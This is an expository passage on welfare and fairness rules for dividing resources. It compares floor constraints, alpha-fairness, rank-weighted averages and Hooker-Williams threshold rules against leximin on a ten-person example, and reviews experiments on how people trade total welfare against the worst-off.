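If the planner in the ten-person problem has checked the data and the tenth person's rate really is 0.01, leximin still gives that person 92% of the unit and leaves everybody with a utility of about 0.009. A planner who can't accept this result can choose from several milder rules, each with a parameter to set.

In this problem, all these rules choose from the same line. Giving the tenth person a utility of $u$ takes $100u$ of the unit, and the other nine turn the rest into utility one for one. Any division that wastes nothing therefore has a total of

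$$(1 - 100u) + u = 1 - 99u.$$

The utilitarian rule sets $u=0$ and leximin sets $u=1/109$. The milder rules differ in how easily the planner can predict the point each selects, and in where that point moves when the facts change.

### A guaranteed floor

The most direct way to soften absolute priority is to guarantee everyone a minimum utility $f$ and then maximise total utility. If $f$ is half of leximin's level, the total is 0.546, almost six times leximin's 0.092. The tenth person's utility falls from 0.0092 to 0.0046. If the other nine share the rest equally, each of them rises from 0.0092 to 0.060.

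The result is always Pareto efficient, because a change that helped someone and hurt nobody would keep everyone at or above the floor and raise the sum. But a floor gives absolute priority to people below it and no priority to anyone above it. If one of the nine has a rate of 1.01 instead of 1, maximising the sum gives that person everything left over after the floors, so they end up with about 0.51 and the other nine people with 0.0046 each. Maximising the product of utilities above the floor instead gives the nine nearly equal shares.

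A planner can use a floor from outside the problem, such as a legal minimum or a medical standard, but a fixed floor may be impossible to meet. If the tenth person's rate were 0.001, a floor of 0.0046 would require more than four units for that person alone. A floor set at half the max-min value is always feasible because it falls with the rate, and meeting it never requires more than half of the unit for the tenth person.

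In *A practical algorithm for balancing the max-min fairness and throughput objectives*, Danna, Mandal and Singh apply a fractional floor to network traffic. They compute the max-min fair rates and then maximise total throughput while each flow keeps at least a fraction $q$ of its own fair rate. An operator can instead fix the throughput and maximise $q$. In the ten-person problem, requiring 90% of the best total limits $q$ to about 0.11.

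Full max-min fairness reduced throughput by 0.27% on Abilene, an American research network with 11 nodes, and by 7.7% on Google's backbone, when demand was twice what each network could serve in full. Neither the load on the links nor the average path length explained the difference, so an operator has to measure the loss on their own network.

The gap between favoured and ordinary users appears in these tests too. On an artificial network of 50 nodes with demand four times what it could serve, Danna and colleagues set $q$ to 0.9. Every flow kept at least 90% of its fair rate, but some received up to 8.1 times theirs. Flows that had equal rates under max-min fairness ended up with very different ones. When the researchers lowered $q$ to 0.7, fewer flows fell below their fair rate, but those that did lost more. They left open whether to limit the largest gain as well as the largest loss, and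 noted that their program could easily include such a limit.

Floors also suit problems where people have claims instead of utilities, such as dividing a bankrupt firm's assets among its creditors. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that gives everyone a fixed amount $L$, or their whole claim if it is smaller, and divides the rest in proportion to what each person is still owed. With 100 to divide between claims of 50 and 100, a floor of 25 leaves 50 to split between remaining claims of 25 and 75, which gives $(37.5, 62.5)$. Without a floor the division would be $(33.3, 66.7)$, and with the largest possible floor it would be $(50, 50)$.

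Unlike leximin on scaled utilities, this method never leaves anyone worse off when the amount to divide increases. People whose claims exceed $L$ also can't gain as a group by shifting claims among themselves. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues point out that the English Premier League divides its television money in a similar way, with an equal share for every club and an extra payment for results.

### α-fairness

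Economists and engineers often use a family of rules called α-fairness, which maximises

$$W_\alpha(u) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{1-\alpha}\displaystyle\sum_i u_i^{1-\alpha} & \alpha \ge 0,\ \alpha \ne 1 \\[2ex] \displaystyle\sum_i \log u_i & \alpha = 1. \end{cases}$$

At $\alpha=0$ this is the sum of utilities. It uses the logarithm at $\alpha=1$ because $(u^{1-\alpha}-1)/(1-\alpha)$ approaches $\log u$ as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and subtracting a constant from every term doesn't change the ranking. Maximising the sum of logarithms is the same as maximising the product of utilities, so $\alpha=1$ gives Nash welfare. As $\alpha$ tends to infinity, the solution on a convex, compact set approaches the leximin optimum.

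This is the same family as Arrow's in the section on absolute priority, with $\alpha = a+1$. *Fair Packing and Covering on a Relative Scale* (2018) traces it to the economist Anthony Atkinson, who used it to rank income distributions, and notes that $\alpha=2$ matches how the internet's main transmission protocol shares bandwidth. Every $\alpha$ above 0 gives a Pareto efficient result. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Energy Resource Allocations* (2024) describes how raising $\alpha$ moves the result through the efficient options, from the one with the largest sum to the max-min solution.

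In the ten-person problem we can find the solution by hand. At the optimum, a little more of the unit must add the same amount to $W_\alpha$ whoever receives it. For a person with rate $r$ and share $s$, that amount is $r(rs)^{-\alpha}$ per unit. Setting it equal for the tenth person and for any of the others gives

$$\frac{\text{tenth person's share}}{\text{anyone else's share}} = 100^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

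| α | Tenth person's share | Tenth person's utility | Utility of each other person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.111 | 1 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.901 |
| 2 | 53% | 0.0053 | 0.053 | 0.479 |
| 4 | 78% | 0.0078 | 0.025 | 0.229 |
| ∞ | 92% | 0.0092 | 0.0092 | 0.092 |

The top row assumes that the nine share equally, though any division among them gives the same sum. Here $\alpha=2$ has the same effect as a floor at 57% of leximin's level, but you can't tell that from the value of $\alpha$ alone.

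The rules give different results when the tenth person is even worse placed. The next table shows that person's share of the unit for two rates.

| Rule | Rate 0.01 | Rate 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 92% | 99.9% |
| α = 2 | 53% | 92% |
| Floor at half the max-min value | 46% | 50% |
| α = 1 | 10% | 10% |
| α = ½ | 0.1% | 0.001% |

As the rate falls towards zero, any $\alpha$ above 1 eventually gives the tenth person almost all of the resource, and any $\alpha$ below 1 gives them almost none. Nash welfare, at $\alpha=1$, gives them a tenth whatever the rate. A planner who chooses $\alpha=2$ to avoid leximin's sensitivity to one badly placed person will still face it if that person's rate is low enough.

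We can set $\alpha$ by deciding how large a loss to a richer person we would accept for a small gain to a poorer one. Chen and Hooker (2020) point out in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* that a small gain to a person at $u_i$ balances a loss $(u_j/u_i)^\alpha$ times as large to a person at $u_j$. If one person has twice as much as another, and we would take up to 4 from the richer to give the poorer 1, then $\alpha=2$. The same $\alpha$ allows a loss of 100 for a gain of 1 when one person has ten times as much as the other. Someone who accepts the first trade but not the second doesn't have a single value of $\alpha$, and it's better to find that out before making the allocation.

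Chen and Hooker still object that $\alpha$ has no meaning outside the formula. Danna and colleagues, taking the operator's side, similarly object that individual users can't see how much bandwidth they gave up for the overall score. Both objections seem right, and they are reasons to use a floor when the people affected will ask for an explanation.

A planner with no data yet can use worst-case limits. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, extended their earlier limits for proportional and max-min fairness to every $\alpha$. If the feasible set is convex and compact and everyone has the same maximum utility, the price of fairness is at most

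$$1 - \min_{1 \le x \le n} \frac{x^{1+1/\alpha} + n - x}{x^{1+1/\alpha} + (n-x)x}.$$

| α | 9 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 32% | 64% |
| 1 | 44% | 81% |
| 2 | 54% | 90% |
| ∞ | 64% | 96% |

Bertsimas and colleagues also found that the smallest utility among $n$ people can fall to a fraction of order $n^{-1/\alpha}$ of its max-min value. For 100 people, ignoring constant factors, that fraction is about a hundredth at $\alpha=1$, a tenth at $\alpha=2$ and two-fifths at $\alpha=5$. They suggest that a manager use such curves to choose $\alpha$ once and then apply it to every decision, because competing airlines, for example, would never agree to a value that changed from day to day.

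Moving to a finite $\alpha$ removes leximin's sudden jumps, but it also removes any fixed minimum for the worst-off person. For indivisible goods, only $\alpha=1$ keeps the EF1 guarantee. Chen and Hooker warn that measuring gains from what people have without an agreement, as in Nash bargaining, can produce an unfair result if that starting point is unfair.

### Weights by rank

We can also weight people by their position in the sorted list. An ordered weighted average maximises

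$$\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,u_{(i)}, \qquad w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots \ge w_n \ge 0.$$

Equal weights give the utilitarian rule, and putting all the weight on the lowest utility gives the maximin rule. Maximizing the sum plus a multiple of the smallest utility is also a special case. The objective can be written as $\sum_{t=1}^{n} (w_t - w_{t+1}) S_t$, where $S_t$ is the total of the $t$ smallest utilities and $w_{n+1}=0$. The coefficients are non-negative because the weights never increase with rank, so we can use the formula for $S_t$ in the section on divisible shares to write the problem as a linear program.

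Such rules look like compromises but often behave like switches. In the ten-person problem, moving a little of the unit to the tenth person gains a hundredth as much utility as it costs the others. The move improves the weighted sum only if $w_1$ is more than 100 times the average of the other weights, and then it keeps doing so until everyone is level. For the mixture

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_i u_i + \lambda \min_i u_i,$$

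the tenth person gets nothing at $\lambda = 0.5$, at 0.9 and at 0.98. Above 0.99 they get 92% of the unit.

The same happens with a popular rule that combines welfare with equality by multiplying the total by one minus the Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same). Chen and Hooker show that this equals the total minus $1/n$ times the sum of the gaps between all pairs of people. For ten people, that is an ordered weighted average whose weights fall evenly from 1.9 for the worst off to 0.1 for the best off, which is far too gradual to help the tenth person at all.

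If the feasible set has curved edges, the solution changes more smoothly with the weights, but there is still no obvious way to choose ten separate weights.

### Switching at a chosen gap

In *Combining Equity and Utilitarianism in a Mathematical Programming Model*, Hooker and Williams use the maximin rule while people's utilities are close together and switch to the sum when the gap exceeds a chosen size $\Delta$. For two people, the score is $2\min(u_1,u_2)+\Delta$ if the gap is at most $\Delta$, and $u_1+u_2$ otherwise. If $\Delta=3$, the options $(4,5)$ and $(3,9)$ score 11 and 12, so $(3,9)$ wins because it has the larger total. If $\Delta=5$, they score 13 and 12, so $(4,5)$ wins because it is better for the worse-off person.

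For $n$ people the score becomes

$$(n-1)\Delta + n\,u_{\min} + \sum_i \max(0,\; u_i - u_{\min} - \Delta).$$

Everybody within $\Delta$ of the lowest utility counts as if they were at the bottom, and the others count in full. The advantage of $\Delta$ over $\alpha$ is that it has the same unit as utility, so a hospital board can discuss whether total health should start to matter at a difference of five years of healthy life.

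Hooker and Williams tried the rule on 33 groups of patients with a budget of £3 million. They measured benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. For $\Delta$ up to 3.3, the rule funded the same treatments as a purely utilitarian rule, and patients averaged 7.54 QALYs. As $\Delta$ rose, money moved from heart bypass operations to kidney dialysis, which costs more per QALY but goes to people with a much worse outlook. Under pure maximin, the average was 7.19 QALYs, less than 5% lower.

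Surprisingly, for intermediate values of $\Delta$, from 5.6 to 15.4, the average was between 7.03 and 7.13, which is lower than under maximin. Hooker and Williams remark that one might discard these settings, since maximin does better on both counts. Anyone who uses a compromise rule on a fixed list of options should therefore compute both extremes as well.

They suggest choosing $\Delta$ by showing the people concerned the allocations that several values would produce in typical cases, then using the most acceptable value for all later decisions. They describe this as political compromise and leave a principled way of choosing $\Delta$ as an open problem.

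The rule has a more serious fault with three or more people. Chen and Hooker found that it can count a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one as a loss, although an earlier survey had stated otherwise. With $\Delta=3$, the vector $(0,0,6)$ scores 9 and $(0,3,3)$ scores 6, because the rule counts anyone within 3 of the bottom as if they were at the bottom. In the ten-person problem, the rule gives the whole unit to one of the nine for any $\Delta$ below about 0.91. Above that, it gives everyone the same utility. The fault doesn't appear in the hospital example because each treatment has a limited benefit.

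Chen and Hooker address this by maximising a series of scores, one for each position in the sorted list. The first, Hooker and Williams's score, fixes the lowest utility. The second gives extra weight to the second-lowest utility, and the series continues until the next person is more than $\Delta$ above the bottom. The remaining utilities are then chosen to maximise their sum. If the first step fixes the tenth person at zero, the second step scores an equal split among the other nine higher than giving everything to one of them. For a large enough $\Delta$, the procedure is exactly leximin. Their tests on health budgets and emergency shelters took at most 18 seconds for each value of $\Delta$.

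The remedy still ranks a transfer to poorer people as an improvement only if the transfer takes equally from everyone above some rank and gives equally to everyone below another. It also can't help the tenth person, whose utility still depends on the first score.

### What people choose

If experiments showed that most people accept absolute priority, there would be less reason to look for milder rules. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, set out to test whether people who don't know their own position would agree on a principle, and whether they would pick Rawls's. Groups of five students chose between four principles:

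- make the lowest income as high as possible
- make the average income as high as possible
- maximise the average, subject to a floor
- maximise the average, subject to a limit on the gap between top and bottom

Each participant then drew an income class at random, and the experimenters paid them according to the principle the group had chosen.

The groups reliably reached unanimous agreement. About three-quarters chose to maximise average income subject to a floor, and almost none chose to maximise the lowest income. The floor principle was again the favourite when Lissowski, Tyszka and Okrasa repeated the experiment in Poland, as Frohlich and Oppenheimer discuss in *Choosing Justice* (1992). In a later American experiment with 470 participants at two sites, people gave the floor principle an average rank of 1.6 among four principles, where 1 was best. Other veil-of-ignorance experiments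 also found little support for Rawls's principle. Only 9% of subjects in Traub and colleagues (2005) and 13.7% in Schildberg-Hörisch (2010) behaved as it requires.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer believe such experiments can make progress where philosophers reasoning alone have not, because a group brings together more points of view than one person can imagine. The experiments do show that people easily agree on a floor. They are weaker as a test of Rawls, because the stakes were a few dollars and his argument is about a whole life. Someone who picks a principle without knowing their own place is also protecting themselves against a bad outcome, so their choice reflects both their view of fairness and their attitude to risk.

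Engelmann and Strobel (2004) removed the risk. In one of their experiments, 68 participants each chose how to pay three people, and the chooser's own payment was 6.4 regardless of the choice.

| Option | Richest | Chooser | Poorest | Total | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 9.4 | 6.4 | 2.6 | 18.4 | 40% |
| Middle | 8.4 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 18.0 | 24% |
| Maximin | 7.4 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 37% |

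The participants split almost evenly between choosing the largest total and choosing the best outcome for the poorest person. Across all their experiments, Engelmann and Strobel concluded that concern for the total, concern for the worst-off and self-interest together explained most choices. But their participants studied economics or business, and when Fehr, Naef and Schmidt repeated the work in 2006, students of other subjects cared much less about the total. The design also leaves out extreme cases, since the richest person never lost more than 2 when the poorest gained 1.2.

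In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) varied the price of fairness. They asked people to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith, who want the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados. Smith gets a smaller amount, the same from either fruit, and the researchers lowered that amount from one version of the question to the next. The third column of this table gives the price of fairness when both get an equal amount of the vitamin.

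| Smith's milligrams per fruit | Equal level | Vitamin lost in total | Chose equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 800 | 11% | 82% |
| 20 | 400 | 44% | 82% |
| 9.1 | 200 | 69% | 37% |

Most respondents accepted a loss of almost half the total to help the person whose body absorbed less, which is strong support for maximin, but they did not accept a loss of more than two-thirds. In another version, the figures from the top row described how much the two men liked the fruit, and only 28% chose to equalise. Hooker and Williams cite this work as evidence that most people prefer maximin in health matters but think it unreasonable when it takes too much from others, which is why Hooker and Williams built in a switch.

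The economist Wulf Gaertner varied the number of people who would benefit instead of the amounts. His questionnaires described a sum of money that could either provide some help for a disabled person or pay for a gifted child's further education. He then added more children who would benefit, one at a time. Many of his German students kept choosing the disabled person however many children he added, as leximin requires, while others switched after one or two. Students in the Baltic states gave the disabled person priority much less often. The respondents had nothing at stake and the questions stopped at a few children, so the answers don't show what anyone would do about 1,000 patients.

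In all the studies, people gave the worst-off extra weight and were willing to give something up to do so. Few participants gave them absolute priority when their own income was at stake, and support for it in the fruit problem fell once the sacrifice was large enough. A floor constraint fits these answers better than leximin, though one can still argue that the participants were wrong.

### Conditions that favour leximin

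A milder rule has to earn its extra parameter, and in some problems leximin costs so little that there is nothing to gain.

The clearest case is a small group whose members could all reach about the same maximum utility. The general limit of Bertsimas and colleagues also covers unequal maxima. If $R$ is the largest maximum divided by the smallest, and we let $\alpha$ grow without limit, their formula simplifies to

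$$1 - \frac{4Rn}{(Rn+1)^2}.$$

This is the limit for $Rn$ people with equal maxima. Four departments whose maxima differ by a factor of 1.5 therefore have the same worst-case loss as six with equal maxima, which is 51% instead of the 36% for four with equal maxima. In the ten-person problem $R$ is 100, so the limit is the same as for a thousand people with equal maxima, and it allows a loss of almost 100%.

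For the same reason, leximin loses less when people differ only modestly in how much they gain from the resource. If the tenth person's rate were 0.5 instead of 0.01, leximin would give them 18% of the unit and lose 9% of the total gain. At a rate of 0.1, the loss would be 47%. In Glazner and Leshem's light-tailed random markets, where such differences average out, the loss vanishes under every max-min allocation, even those that break ties badly.

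Lotteries help when the options are fixed or the items are indivisible, because with a lottery the limits above apply to expected utilities. People must be willing to accept the result of the draw, which is easier to ask of them when allocating classrooms than when allocating medicine.

Leximin also fits goods that everyone needs up to a point, such as clean water or basic food. Suppose each of the ten people needs a utility of 0.005, and anything above that counts as a different, less urgent good. Meeting the need takes 0.5 of the unit for the tenth person and 0.045 for the other nine combined, which leaves 0.455 to distribute by any rule we like. Leximin applied to needs then gives the same result as a floor at 0.005. If the supply shrinks to half a unit, the floor constraint has no solution because the need can't be met for everyone, but leximin still gives each person a utility of about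 0.0046.
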